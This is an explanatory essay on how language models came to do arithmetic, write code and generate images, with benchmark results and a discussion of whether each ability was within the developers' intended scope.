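If a model made a carrying error in 1% of these columns, it would complete a 20-digit sum, which has about four of them, without a carrying error 96% of the time. For a 100-digit sum, this falls to 82%.

Misalignment has more to do with how numbers are split into tokens. GPT-5's tokenizer splits a long number into three-digit tokens from the left, and any remaining one or two digits form a shorter token at the end. GPT-5 was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, which leaves no short token. *Evaluating Transformer Language Models on Arithmetic Operations Using Number Decomposition* (2023) had avoided uneven tokens by training a GPT-2 model to break numbers into separate digits before calculating. The model then did well at four- and five-digit addition and subtraction, where the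 far larger GPT-3 had struggled, but multiplication remained harder.

The newest large models do much better at multiplication than GPT-3 did. In June 2026 the GitHub user sanand0 reported, in *LLM Mental Math*, an informal test of seven multiplications, each repeated five times, the largest with two nine-digit numbers. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each answered all 35 questions correctly, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 32 right and Amazon Nova 2 Lite got 10.

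This evidence is weaker than it looks. The problems were fixed and had memorable digits, such as 1,234 × 5,678 and 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. People are far more likely to have published those products than the product of two random nine-digit numbers. Models of this generation can also work through a problem in hidden text before they reply. The test shows that they can answer these questions correctly, but not whether they can do so in one step.

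Bolton and colleagues gave five small open models 16,991 multiplications in the form "*a* × *b* =" and allowed at most ten tokens for each reply, which left no room for working. Accuracy ranged from 25.0% for Llama-3.2-3B to 60.8% for Qwen3.5-0.8B. Nearly half of the problems had only two-digit numbers, so these averages overstate how well the models multiply larger numbers. Qwen3.5-2B, for example, got 26.5% of three-digit by three-digit products right.

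That model's wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average. When its tens digit was wrong, the digit was still correctly odd or even 92.7% of the time, compared with 44.4% for random errors. The model seems to have retained the digit's remainder after division by 2 even when it got the exact digit wrong, as one would expect if it represented numbers by angles. The effect was weaker in two related Qwen models and absent in the Llama and Gemma models, so it may not be a general feature of how models multiply.

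### Why multiplication is hard to learn

Adding two *n*-digit numbers takes about *n* small steps, but multiplying them requires *n*² products of single digits. Two four-digit numbers need 16 such products, and two nine-digit numbers need 81. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which uses multiplication to test how models perform on larger numbers, treats this growth as the main difficulty.

The middle columns of the answer contain the most products. In a four-digit by four-digit multiplication, the columns from right to left contain 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2 and 1 of them, before any carrying. The last digit of the answer depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and a good estimate of the answer's size usually gives the first. To multiply 36 by 59, for instance, a model could estimate a little over 2,000 and notice that 6 × 9 ends in 4, but it would still be missing the two middle digits of 2,124.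 A rough size and a last digit are enough to work out 36 + 59, but they don't determine the middle digits of a long product. That fits the experiment in which a model quickly learned the digits at either end and then got stuck.

Bigger versions of the model didn't solve this. According to the University of Chicago's *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?*, models with 2 to 12 layers (successive stages of processing) that had standard training correctly answered less than 1% of problems multiplying two four-digit numbers. The researchers then trained a model on worked solutions, gradually removing the steps. Dataconomy's *Standard AI models fail simple math without specialized training* (2025) reports that this model reached 100%. Its early layers computed products of pairs of digits and stored them where later layers could find them. The researchers could also read the running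 totals from its internal state, but not from that of the model that had failed.

*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* concludes that ordinary next-token training doesn't encourage a model to connect digits that are far apart. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that multiplication itself needs no such connections, because each step of the schoolbook method uses only two digits and a carry. On this view, the difficulty comes from how the problem is laid out for the model. That is a fair criticism of calling multiplication inherently long-range, but the schoolbook method also needs somewhere to write the intermediate results, and a model that must answer immediately has only its internal state to hold them.

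### Written steps and calculators

When a model writes out its working, it can use each step as input for the next instead of having to find the whole answer at once. This can greatly reduce the size of model needed for a task. In experiments that Wei and colleagues cite, written steps began to help LaMDA models with eight-digit addition at only 40 million parameters, whereas GPT-3 had needed 175 billion to get even a quarter of four-digit sums right. The small models had extra training on the task, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of written steps, but it shows that there is no fixed model size at which an ability must emerge.

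*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) shows on a small scale how post-training may bring such an ability out. Its models were trained on multiplications, of which only a fraction, such as 10% or 25%, included the working and the rest gave just the answer. After next-token training, a model that always chose the likeliest token got almost nothing right. In some runs, though, a model that sampled its tokens according to their probabilities was right about as often as the working had appeared in the training data. It could apparently multiply when it happened to write out the steps, which a test of only the likeliest answer would have missed. Reinforcement learning then apparently taught it to write out the steps every time, and accuracy with the likeliest tokens rose to 100%.

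Models also make mistakes when they write out their working. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) tested reasoning models in ordinary base 10 and in base 7, in which people rarely write sums. The models used an average of 7,391 tokens for multiplication in base 7, compared with 2,702 for addition in base 10. On six-digit multiplication in base 7, R1-14B was right on the first attempt 14% of the time, but solved 84% of the problems at least once in 32 attempts. It evidently had some way to reach the answers but could not follow it reliably.

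A model with a calculator does little of the arithmetic itself, but it still has to choose the right operation, pass the numbers on correctly and copy the result. Bie and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was much more accurate at long addition when it could run short programs. Its remaining errors occurred when it didn't use the tool or copied the answer wrongly. Earlier, *Limitations of Language Models in Arithmetic and Symbolic Induction* (2022) tested GPT-3 on sums of up to 30 digits when it answered directly, wrote out steps or could call programs. A claim that a model "can multiply" is incomplete unless it specifies which of these conditions applied.

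### Is arithmetic within the intended scope?

Under the training objective, arithmetic is within scope, unless only prediction itself counts.

GPT-3's training data included addition, although OpenAI found less than 1% of the three-digit test problems there in the forms it searched for. Wei and colleagues write that emergent tasks are "not explicitly included in pre-training". For addition, this can only mean that nobody put the examples there on purpose, since the search did find some. Long multiplication comes closer to exceeding the training data. There are about 8 × 10¹⁷ ordered pairs of nine-digit numbers, more than two million times the 300 billion tokens on which OpenAI trained GPT-3, so almost none of them will have appeared in training. A model that could multiply any such pair would go beyond its training examples, but not beyond the kind of task they demonstrate. GPT-3 didn't exceed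 its training text in accuracy either, since most published sums are presumably right and most of its five-digit answers were wrong.

By the developer's documents, GPT-3's arithmetic is within scope, but only because OpenAI's invitation to try almost any task in English was so broad.

The developers' expectations are as unclear as they were for GPT-2's translations. Brown and colleagues tested arithmetic, so they must have thought it possible, but the next largest model scored 8.4% on three-digit addition, which gave them little reason to expect 80.4% from the largest. If the standard is whether they imagined the ability, arithmetic was within scope. If it is whether they could have predicted the level of performance, the answer depends on the dispute about scoring, because a smoother measure would have made the result less surprising.

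On the selection standard, adding or multiplying long numbers in one step is outside the scope. A calculator uses less computation and doesn't drop carries, so this ability explains little about why anyone keeps or adopts a language model. Working through a mathematical problem in writing and recognising when to use a calculator are within scope, because they do give people reason to adopt a model, even one that would get the same sum wrong in one step.

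## Writing code

Many people use language models to write programs. This ability first appeared as a by-product of training GPT-3 on web text. About a year later, OpenAI had another model, Codex, whose main purpose was programming.

### Code in GPT-3's web text

OpenAI did not train GPT-3 on a dedicated collection of code. Brown and colleagues list five sources of training text: a filtered copy of Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), an expanded version of GPT-2's Reddit-linked pages, two collections of books, and English Wikipedia. But web pages contain code in tutorials, forum answers and shared files. GitHub, a site where programmers store and publish code, was among the 15 largest sources of GPT-2's training text. Brown and colleagues sorted their tests of GPT-3 into nine groups, none of which was programming.

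De Vynck, Lerman and Tiku's *Microsoft's AI chatbot is going off the rails* (The Washington Post, 2023) reports what Dario Amodei, a former vice president of research at OpenAI who co-founded Anthropic, said at a conference in February 2023. Amodei said that OpenAI found unanticipated abilities while training GPT-3, such as speaking Italian and coding in Python. After the release, he said, the company learned from a user's tweet that GPT-3 could also make websites in JavaScript. He added that developers have to release a model "to a million people" before they discover some of its abilities.

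"Unanticipated" comes from the reporters' paraphrase. Some ability in Italian should not have been a complete surprise, because Brown and colleagues had deliberately included more foreign-language text than GPT-2's developers had, and they tested GPT-3 on translation.

Amodei did not name the user, but the description fits Sharif Shameem, a web developer. *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless*, an MIT Technology Review article from July 2020, reports that Shameem got GPT-3 to lay out web pages from requests such as "a button that looks like a watermelon". It also quotes the programmer John Carmack, who called the discovery that GPT-3 could write code "almost accidental".

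In a later interview, Amodei and Midha's *Improving AI* (2023), Amodei said that GPT-3's ability to write Python really surprised him, because OpenAI "hadn't actually done any work" to produce it. He estimated that 0.1% to 1% of the text the company had collected was Python. If the same share held during training, GPT-3 was trained on 300 million to 3 billion tokens of Python, and Python's share of its data would be 4 to 40 times French's share of GPT-2's. Amodei acknowledged that GPT-3 could have memorised much of what it wrote, but said, without describing a test, that it could also produce programs that were nowhere on GitHub.

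OpenAI acted on the discovery quickly. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, recall that early experiments with GPT-3 had produced simple Python programs from English descriptions. They found this exciting because OpenAI had not explicitly trained GPT-3 to write code. They collected the training data for Codex in May 2020, the month OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper and about two months before Shameem's demonstration. OpenAI was apparently already preparing to train a model to write code when people outside the company were marvelling that GPT-3 could do it.

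### Testing programs by running them

To measure this ability, Chen and colleagues wrote HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Each problem gives the first line of a Python function and a docstring, which describes what the function should do. The model writes the rest, and it solves the problem only if its function passes every automated test. Problems have an average of 7.7 tests each. The researchers wrote the problems by hand because Codex had trained on much of GitHub, where people post solutions to well-known exercises.

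The researchers ran Codex's programs because comparing them with a reference solution would have been misleading. Programs that look different can do the same thing, and changing one symbol can change what a program does. When the researchers scored the programs with BLEU, the measure of overlap that OpenAI had used for GPT-2's translations, incorrect programs often scored higher than correct ones.

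The main score, pass@1, is the percentage of problems that a model solves with a single attempt. More generally, pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. The researchers generated *n* = 200 attempts at each problem, counted the *c* correct ones, and averaged this quantity over all the problems:

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. The fraction is the chance that all *k* chosen attempts are wrong. When *k* is 1, the formula reduces to *c*/*n*.

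One problem gives a function that scrambles text by rotating it in groups of three characters, and asks for another function that undoes this. Codex had about a 1 in 200 chance of success on each attempt. With one correct attempt out of 200, pass@1 is 0.5%, but pass@100 is 50%, because half of all selections of 100 attempts include the correct one. Codex solved an easier problem, adding 1 to every number in a list, 90% of the time.

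| Model | Parameters | Code in the training text | pass@1 (%) | pass@100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT models | up to 12 billion | Whatever the web pages contained | about 0 | about 0 for the smaller models |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 8% from GitHub, among many other sources | 11.6 | 27.7 |
| Codex | 300 million | 100 billion tokens of training on code | 13.2 | 36.3 |
| Codex | 12 billion | 100 billion tokens of training on code | 28.8 | 72.3 |

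GPT-J, a freely available model from outside OpenAI, scored 11.6% with half as many parameters as the largest GPT model in this comparison. The smaller Codex model did slightly better with a twentieth of GPT-J's parameters. The models differ in other ways, but the amount of code in their training seems to have mattered much more than their size.

All of these models learned from next-token prediction. They could learn to write code from descriptions this way because a Python docstring normally comes just before the code it describes, so a model has to follow the docstring to predict the code well. Describing existing code requires the less common order, and Chen and colleagues found it hard to get Codex to do it. They had to train a separate model on examples with the code first and the docstring second. Some of its descriptions resembled what programmers write but were of little use, such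 as "I just found this function online".

### Why GPT-3 could impress and still score zero

The most important reason may be that these results come from different models. Chen and colleagues write in their summary that GPT-3 solved 0% of HumanEval, but their graph shows that score for a 12-billion-parameter GPT model. The GPT-3 that outside developers used had 175 billion parameters. That model had done far better on three-digit addition than the 13-billion-parameter version, so it might also have scored above zero on HumanEval. The smaller model's result therefore doesn't contradict Amodei's story.

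Demonstrations also make a model look better than a test would, because the person giving one may try 20 prompts and publish the best result. Codex would have failed the unscrambling problem 199 times out of 200, but someone who kept trying could have shown it giving a perfect answer. Selection cannot explain every good result, though, since the smaller GPT models scored close to zero on HumanEval even with 100 attempts per problem.

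The prompt also matters. According to the MIT Technology Review article, Shameem adjusted GPT-3 to produce web code instead of prose. A HumanEval problem starts with a function and its docstring but includes no solved examples to show the model what kind of answer to give.

Many different pages would satisfy a request for a button that looks like a watermelon, including ones with a slightly wrong shade of green. A function that adds up the odd numbers in even positions of a list has to return the right number on every test, and even Codex wrote a correct one only 17% of the time. Both results are evidence of some ability to write code, but only the second kind of task measures whether someone could rely on that ability.

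### From by-product to product

Amodei told Midha he had concluded that if a model could learn so much from the little Python in GPT-3's data, developers could improve it greatly by adding more. Chen and colleagues did this with Codex, continuing the next-token training of GPT models on 159 GB of Python from GitHub. They trained on 100 billion tokens, which, by Amodei's estimate, was 33 to 333 times as much Python as GPT-3 had seen.

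Codex's developers had expected its original training on prose to help, since HumanEval's descriptions are in English. That training made Codex learn faster but did not improve its final results, perhaps because there was already so much code to learn from. Codex is therefore a poor example of a language model acquiring programming from general knowledge of language, since it learned to write code mostly by training on code.

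OpenAI discovered that GPT-3 could write code, and that skill led to a product. By July 2021, a separate production version of Codex was powering GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code to programmers as they work.

Codex still had serious weaknesses. Chen and colleagues estimated that a strong student who had taken an introductory course would solve more of HumanEval than Codex, despite having read far less code. They also gave Codex chains of simple instructions, such as converting text to lower case and then removing every third character. Each additional instruction divided its success rate by two or three, so four more would leave between a sixteenth and an eighty-first of the original rate. A programmer who can follow two such instructions can usually follow six. As with the carries in a long sum, even a small chance of error at each step could ruin a long program, and Codex's chance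 of error was large.

Another weakness came from the training objective. When the code in a prompt contained subtle bugs, Codex wrote worse code than it was capable of, even when the prompt asked for correct code. The difference was greater in larger models. This would make sense if programs with one bug tend to contain others, because buggy code would then be a good prediction of what comes next. Chen and colleagues describe this as a failure to do what the user wants, since the model was able to do better.

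Their first remedy was to choose the examples more carefully. They gathered about 10,000 problems from programming contests and interview practice, and about 40,000 more from functions that real projects ran during their tests. They had Codex try each problem 100 times and discarded those it never solved, since many of these were probably unclear or impossible. They then trained it further to predict the next token of the correct solutions. The resulting model, Codex-S, solved 37.7% of HumanEval on its first attempt. When it made 100 attempts and the researchers kept the one with the highest average probability per token, the score rose to 44.5%. When they kept one that passed the tests, the score was 77.5%. The model could often write a correct program, but its probabilities were not a very good guide to which one was correct.

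Reinforcement learning can close some of the gap between the code that programmers would probably write and code that works, by rewarding programs that pass tests. Developers no longer need human solutions for the model to imitate, but they do need tests that a wrong program can't easily pass. This changes the purpose of training more than adding GitHub data did, because Codex was still learning to write what programmers would probably write.

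Scores rose quickly after 2021. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) lists HumanEval scores of 47.0% for code-davinci-002, a later OpenAI model, and 69.5% for Phind-CodeLlama. It lists 23.7% for the largest version of LLaMA, Meta's general language model. Writing code had thus become a normal ability of general models. Published scores for the same model sometimes differ.

By 2026, developers were planning for code well before post-training. For example, NVIDIA's midtraining recipe deliberately included a large share of code changes.

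Developers may also teach a model to program for reasons that have little to do with software. Amodei saw GPT-3's ability to write Python as early evidence that larger models would become good at reasoning. The host of the Dwarkesh Podcast later asked him whether reinforcement learning is meant to teach particular skills or a more general ability to learn. If it is meant to teach the general ability, developers train models on code partly for that purpose, and the skills that come with coding, such as finding security flaws, may again surprise them.

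### Is programming within the intended scope?

Whether a language model was meant to write code depends on the model and the date. It is reasonable to say that GPT-3 was not meant to write code in early 2020, but wrong to say this about Codex a year later, even though both models learned from next-token prediction. It is hard to find a standard by which programming is outside the scope of a 2026 model trained with NVIDIA's recipe.

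A program is a sequence of tokens, so the training objective of every model here covers programs. Under the stricter reading, where only prediction is in scope, programming was unintended for both GPT-3 and Codex. It is no longer unintended once developers reward models for writing programs that pass tests, because the objective then includes producing working code.

Programming was within scope for both GPT-3 and the NVIDIA models because their training data included code. GPT-3's programs would be out of scope only if the same programs had to appear in the data, and Amodei's remark about programs that were not on GitHub suggests that some of them did not. There is little reason to think that GPT-3 or Codex wrote better code than their training examples, since most published code presumably works better than theirs did.

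It is more debatable whether OpenAI's invitation to try GPT-3 on almost any task in English includes coding. Turning an English description into a web page probably qualifies, but completing a Python file with no English in it might not. The NVIDIA researchers explicitly say they designed their training to prepare models for work with software.

Programming was briefly outside GPT-3's scope, if scope means what the developer expected. OpenAI knew before the release that the model could write Python, but was surprised afterwards that it could also write JavaScript. With Codex, OpenAI could forecast performance. Chen and colleagues found that doubling the number of parameters lowered the loss on code by about 9%, and that pass@1 rose smoothly from 2% at 12 million parameters to 28.8% at 12 billion. Amodei nevertheless said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that models sometimes learn to code very abruptly,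 so even a developer who expects the skill may not know when it will appear.

Under the selection standard, the answer to whether programming exceeded GPT-3's intended scope changed after its release. OpenAI did not train GPT-3 for its programming ability, but demonstrations like Shameem's gave other developers a reason to use it. Programming was already a reason to build Codex and the NVIDIA models.

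## Drawing and generating images

People call four different things image generation by a language model. A model that can write programs can draw by writing one that produces a picture. A text model can also predict the brightness of pixels one after another, if someone writes the pixels as characters. Developers can train a model on images converted into tokens. Or the language model can send the request to a separate image generator. The results may look alike to a user, but they give very different evidence about what next-token prediction teaches.

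### Drawing by writing code

The best-known example comes from *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), in which Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for making diagrams in documents. GPT-4 had to specify the shape, size and position of each part of the animal in numbers, and its code produced a recognisable unicorn. A single drawing is weak evidence, as were the early demonstrations of GPT-3's programs.

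*A Vision Check-up for Language Models* (Sharma, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) tested the ability more systematically. It asked two GPT-3.5 models and a text-only version of GPT-4 to draw 1,500 arrangements of shapes, 1,000 objects and 1,000 scenes by writing code in four programming languages. Llama 2, GPT-J and GPT-2 couldn't reliably write drawing programs that ran, so drawing this way depends heavily on coding skill.

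The researchers scored the pictures with CLIP, a model that measures how well a caption fits an image. They checked how high CLIP ranked the correct caption among all captions of the same type. Scores were highest for shapes, lower for objects and lowest for scenes. The models could draw a row of bicycles and a cake shaped like a car, but their pictures lacked texture, and objects that should have touched often didn't. All the models had trouble drawing digits.

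The models were much worse at recognising what a drawing program depicts. Sharma and colleagues gave people two minutes to draw an object or scene, and recorded each drawing as code. The drawings were new, so they could not have been in the training data, and the code had no comments or variable names that might reveal the subject. The models then chose one of five descriptions, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. GPT-4 scored 23.4% on objects and 21.2% on scenes. One GPT-3.5 model scored 38.0% on scenes but only 22.8% on objects.

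A person who can draw a frog can recognise a drawing of one. Language models may be worse at recognising drawings than at making them because, in their training text, the words "draw a frog" usually come before the program that draws it. Codex similarly wrote code from descriptions better than it described code. However, the quick human drawings used to test recognition also look different from the models' own, so the order of the text may not fully explain the difference.

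Models could often draw better than their first attempts showed. When the researchers told GPT-3.5 that its code did not accurately represent the subject and asked it to do better, its pictures improved. After 20 rounds, they were nearly as good as GPT-4's. Revising this way produced better pictures than taking the best of 20 separate attempts, even though the model saw only its code, not the pictures.

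Sharma and colleagues then blended about 80,000 of the drawings to make 1.3 million images and trained an image-recognition network on them without labels. They kept the network fixed and trained one final layer to sort real photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard collection. The table shows how accuracy depended on the images used in the first stage.

| Images in the first stage | Photographs classified correctly (%) |
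|---|---|
| None | 4.4 |
| Fractals | 23.9 |
| Drawings by language models | 36.2 |
| Pictures from a large collection of image programs | 44.8 |
| That collection and the language models' drawings | 46.0 |
| Real photographs of places | 55.6 |

The final layer learned from real photographs, so the system did not learn to recognise them from text alone. But the drawings were much more useful than fractals, so they clearly contained information about how things look. Adding them to the existing collection of image programs raised the score by only 1.2 percentage points here and about 0.1 on a second test with 100 categories. Leaving out GPT-4's drawings lowered the combined score only from 46.0% to 45.8%, so the result depends little on GPT-4. This matters because OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's training data, and a model that doesn't accept images may still have been trained on them.

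### The pelican test

Since then, the programmer Simon Willison has tested most major new models with the prompt "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle". SVG is a text format that describes a picture as a list of shapes with coordinates and colours. In *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* (2026), Willison explains that pelicans and bicycles are both hard to draw and that pelicans can't ride bicycles.

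In November 2025, Willison called even the best models' attempts to draw a pelican riding a bicycle "laughably awful" (*What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?*). Three months later, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro worked for more than five minutes and drew a pelican with a leg on each side of the frame and a fish in the basket (Willison, *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, 2026). In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra on its lowest setting drew a better pelican than GPT-5.6 Sol on any setting, but Willison noted that below its highest setting Astra still didn't reliably put a leg on each side of the frame (*The Pelican comparison grid for Astra is pretty interesting*, 2026).

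By November, Willison was getting recognisable pelicans on bicycles from three Gemini 4 models at every setting he tried. The most elaborate, from Gemini 4 Carbon, took 20,305 tokens and included a sailor cap. The cheaper Gemini 4 Hydrogen used 5,311 tokens on the same setting and drew a plain bird with almost no scenery. These are one person's judgements, usually of one picture per setting, so small differences between models mean little, but the improvement over the year is unlikely to be due to luck.

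Many of these models also accept images, so their pelicans don't show what a model can learn from text alone. Tencent's Hy4 Preview is more informative because it accepts only text. In August 2026 it drew for Willison a white pelican on a red bicycle, with both feet on the pedals. But SVG is text, and Tencent may have trained the model on many SVG files.

The test is now famous enough that developers might train for it. Willison doubts this, mainly because he would catch them. If a model drew an excellent pelican on a bicycle, he would ask it for other animals on other vehicles and see whether those were much worse. He also quotes Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI, who wrote that "we do not hill climb on svg art", meaning that the company doesn't tune its models to draw better SVGs.

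Castillo (2026), in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, carried out Willison's check on a larger scale. He had seven models draw eight animals on six vehicles, three times each, for a total of 1,008 pictures. Another model rated the animal, the vehicle and the action in each picture from 1 to 5. Pelicans on bicycles came 42nd out of 48 combinations. That alone proves little, because the combination may be unusually hard, so Castillo used a statistical model that roughly splits each score into parts:

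score = the lab's general standard + the difficulty of the combination + the lab's extra skill with pelicans + its extra skill with bicycles + its extra skill with pelicans on bicycles.

If one lab had trained on Willison's prompt, its last term should be high. None of the seven labs' terms was clearly different from zero, but the margin of error was about 0.6 points either way, so Castillo could have missed a moderate boost. The terms also compare each lab with the average of all seven. If all the labs had trained on the prompt to the same extent, pelicans on bicycles would have looked like an easier combination, and no lab would have stood out.

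Castillo also looked for signs of memorised pictures. All 21 pelicans on bicycles faced right, but so did 81% of all the animals on bicycles, which makes the pelicans' direction weaker evidence of memorisation.

A model could learn from the test by accident, since Willison publishes the results. In 2025 he joked that a model trained on his collection would draw very strange pelicans, but training on it becomes less harmful as the collection gains more good drawings. Steve Cosman has since made a set of mislabelled pictures to pollute the training data, including a bear on a snowboard labelled as a pelican. Willison applauds the effort in *scosman/pelicans_riding_bicycles* (2026).

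Castillo's method can't detect whether a lab trains its models to write SVG in general, because all 48 combinations would improve together. Google is the only lab Willison knows to have invested in SVG specifically. It advertised better SVG animation when it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Jeff Dean, who leads work on Gemini, posted a video with a pelican on a bicycle, a frog on a penny-farthing and a giraffe in a tiny car. People outside the large labs do this kind of training too. For example, Surya Narreddi used reinforcement learning to teach a Qwen model to write programs that paint watercolours.

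If a model were trained on the exact prompt, a good drawing of a pelican would no longer be evidence that it could draw anything else. The test is still a fair measure of drawing if the model is trained on SVG in general, but drawing is then an intended skill.

### Predicting pixels with a text model

A program that predicts the next symbol can also compress files. If it gives the true next symbol a probability of *p*, storing that symbol takes about

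−log₂ *p* bits.

This is the training loss measured in bits instead of nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats). A grey pixel normally takes 8 bits, enough for 256 levels of brightness. A predictor that considers all the levels equally likely still needs 8 bits per pixel. If it gives each pixel's true level a probability of 1/16, it needs only 4, which halves the file size.

Arithmetic coding uses such probabilities to compress a file. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first symbols in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the part for the true symbol, divides that part among the possible second symbols, and continues to the end of the file. The length of the last part is the product of the probabilities assigned to the true symbols, so a good predictor ends with a longer part, which takes fewer bits to identify. To recover the file, a computer runs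 the same predictor, makes the same divisions, and reads off which part was chosen each time.

*Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with the four letters AIXI. The example ends with the interval from 0.322 to 0.341, which seven bits are enough to identify. Storing the letters at one byte each would take 32 bits.

They then compressed images with Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters. They cut patches of 32 by 64 pixels from ImageNet photographs, converted them to greyscale, and put the rows end to end. Because Chinchilla reads text, they halved each brightness value to fit the 128 characters of ASCII. A pixel with a brightness of 130, for example, became character 65, a capital A. Halving loses one bit per pixel, which they stored separately and counted in the compressed file's size.

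Chinchilla compressed the patches to 43.4% of their original size according to the paper's summary, or 48.0% according to its results table. Both figures are better than that of PNG, a common image format, which compressed them to 58.5%. At 48.0%, Chinchilla needed about 3.8 bits per pixel, equivalent to typically giving the right brightness a probability of 1 in 14. For PNG, the equivalent probability is about 1 in 26.

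PNG is a fairly weak baseline here. When Delétang and colleagues gave it the same small pieces of data as Chinchilla, it compressed them to 61.7% of their original size, slightly worse than the 60.9% for FLAC, a format designed for sound. A 1-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla did no better than either, at 62.2%.

The comparison also leaves out the size of the model. Decompressing the file requires Chinchilla, which takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. The test data were 1 gigabyte, so including the model raises the total to 140 times the size of the original. At a compression rate of 48.0%, the savings over PNG would make up for storing the model only after about 1,300 gigabytes of such patches.

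Chinchilla's training data matter more for the question of scope. They came from websites, Wikipedia, GitHub and books. Delétang and colleagues think it possible but unlikely that some of the websites contained images encoded as text, so Chinchilla probably was not trained on pixels written this way. Its parameters did not change during the test, but its predictions improved as it read more of a patch, apparently because it picked up regularities such as how brightness varies from one pixel to the next.

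Training on text doesn't guarantee that a model can compress images. Delétang and colleagues also trained small models on Wikipedia alone, and one with 3.2 million parameters more than doubled the size of the image data. Chinchilla was far bigger and was trained on much more varied text, so the experiment doesn't show whether size or variety explains the difference.

Predicting pixels better also didn't enable Chinchilla to draw. Given the left half of every row of a photograph, it continued each row separately. Its continuations were less noisy than those of gzip, a general-purpose compression program, but still incoherent. Each badly chosen pixel became part of the input for the next, so the errors built up.

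The ability may not extend far beyond the data in these tests. Delétang and colleagues reported that Chinchilla also beat FLAC on speech recordings whose sound quality they had reduced. *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (2026) tried the same approach with other text-trained models on a wider range of recordings, and FLAC compressed better in nearly every case. Increasing the model's size from 7 to 13 billion parameters hardly helped and often made compression worse. These results are a reason to doubt that text-trained models predict every kind of data well, though they don't contradict the results for images.

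### Training on image tokens

OpenAI had deliberately applied next-token prediction to images several years earlier. *Illiterate DALL-E Learns to Compose* (2021) explains that Image GPT (2020) treats an image as a sequence of tokens and predicts them row by row, each from the ones before it. Image GPT has the design of a language model but learned from pictures instead of text.

OpenAI trained DALL-E (2021) on captions as well as images. According to its paper, *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation*, using pixels directly would have taken too much memory, since an image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 colour values. The researchers first trained a separate network to compress each image into a grid of 32 by 32 tokens, each with 8,192 possible values, and to turn the grid back into a picture. This loses some detail but makes the sequence 192 times shorter. They then trained a transformer on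 sequences of up to 256 text tokens followed by the 1,024 image tokens.

A DALL-E user supplies only a caption. The transformer predicts the image tokens one by one, and a second network converts them into pixels. The transformer learns to follow captions because doing so lowers its loss, which is also why GPT-2 learned some translation. For example, tokens for white patches are more likely when a caption mentions snow, so a model that connects the two predicts the image tokens better.

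*Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2024), a survey, describes a similar system called CogView. It generates several pictures for each description and uses CLIP to choose the one that fits best.

In March 2025, OpenAI added image generation to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The company described the method as autoregressive, meaning the model produces an image in pieces, each dependent on the earlier ones. It published few details, and such a system may not rely on next-token prediction alone. The survey *Autoregressive Models in Vision* (2024) covers designs that combine next-token prediction with diffusion, which starts from random noise and gradually removes it to leave a picture.

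The developers of all these systems intended them to generate images. They collected the pictures and chose how to turn them into tokens. Individual results can still be surprising. *Illiterate DALL-E Learns to Compose* calls it impressive that DALL-E can produce a coherent picture when someone rearranges the words of a caption almost arbitrarily. The model may never have seen such a scene, but it was trained to draw what a caption describes.

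### Passing the request to another model

A chatbot can also supply pictures without being able to draw. It writes a description, sends it to an image generator and shows the user the result. ChatGPT worked this way after OpenAI connected it to DALL-E 3 in 2023. The picture is then evidence of what the image generator can do. The language model may deserve credit for a good description, but it could write the same description without being able to draw any of it. The same question of how to divide credit arises when testing models that use other tools.

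Judging a system's abilities from a picture requires knowing how the system made it. In September 2026, Willison (2026) asked ChatGPT Images 2.5, an OpenAI image generator, for a photo of a Fabergé egg themed on a television series. He then gave the picture to GPT-6 Astra and asked it to build the egg in Blender, a program for 3D modelling. By writing code, Astra made a detailed model of the open egg, with a small figure and cacti inside, in nearly 18 minutes. This shows that Astra could turn a flat picture into a 3D object, but not that it could design the egg, because the design came from the image generator.

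Developers' demonstrations can mix drawing with image generation. Google demonstrated Gemini 4 Carbon with a 3D game in which a pelican cycles around the company's campus. Carbon directed other agents, which built the objects in Blender from reference pictures made by other Google models, including the image generator Nano Banana. The game is good evidence that Carbon can coordinate a large project, but much weaker evidence that it could have worked out for itself what the objects should look like.

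### Which of these did developers intend?

Chinchilla, DALL-E and the base models behind GPT-4 and its predecessors all learned by minimizing the same next-token loss. The tokens can be pieces of TikZ code, characters that stand for grey pixels, or squares of a picture. The loss formula is the same for all of these, so whether image generation was intended depends on the data and on what the developers built around the objective. In the table, "yes" means the task is within scope.

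| Standard | Drawing by code (GPT-4 in 2023) | Predicting pixels (Chinchilla) | Image tokens (DALL-E) | Using a separate image generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training objective | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for writing the request |
| Training data | Yes, if other drawing programs count | Probably not | Yes | Yes, for writing descriptions |
| Developer's documents | Undecided | Only if they are very broad | Yes | Yes, for the whole product |
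| Developer's expectations | Unclear | No, if the surprise counts | Yes | Yes |
| Selection | Hardly | No | Yes | Yes, for the whole product |

On the stricter reading of the objective, where only prediction itself is intended, every entry in the first row would be "no".

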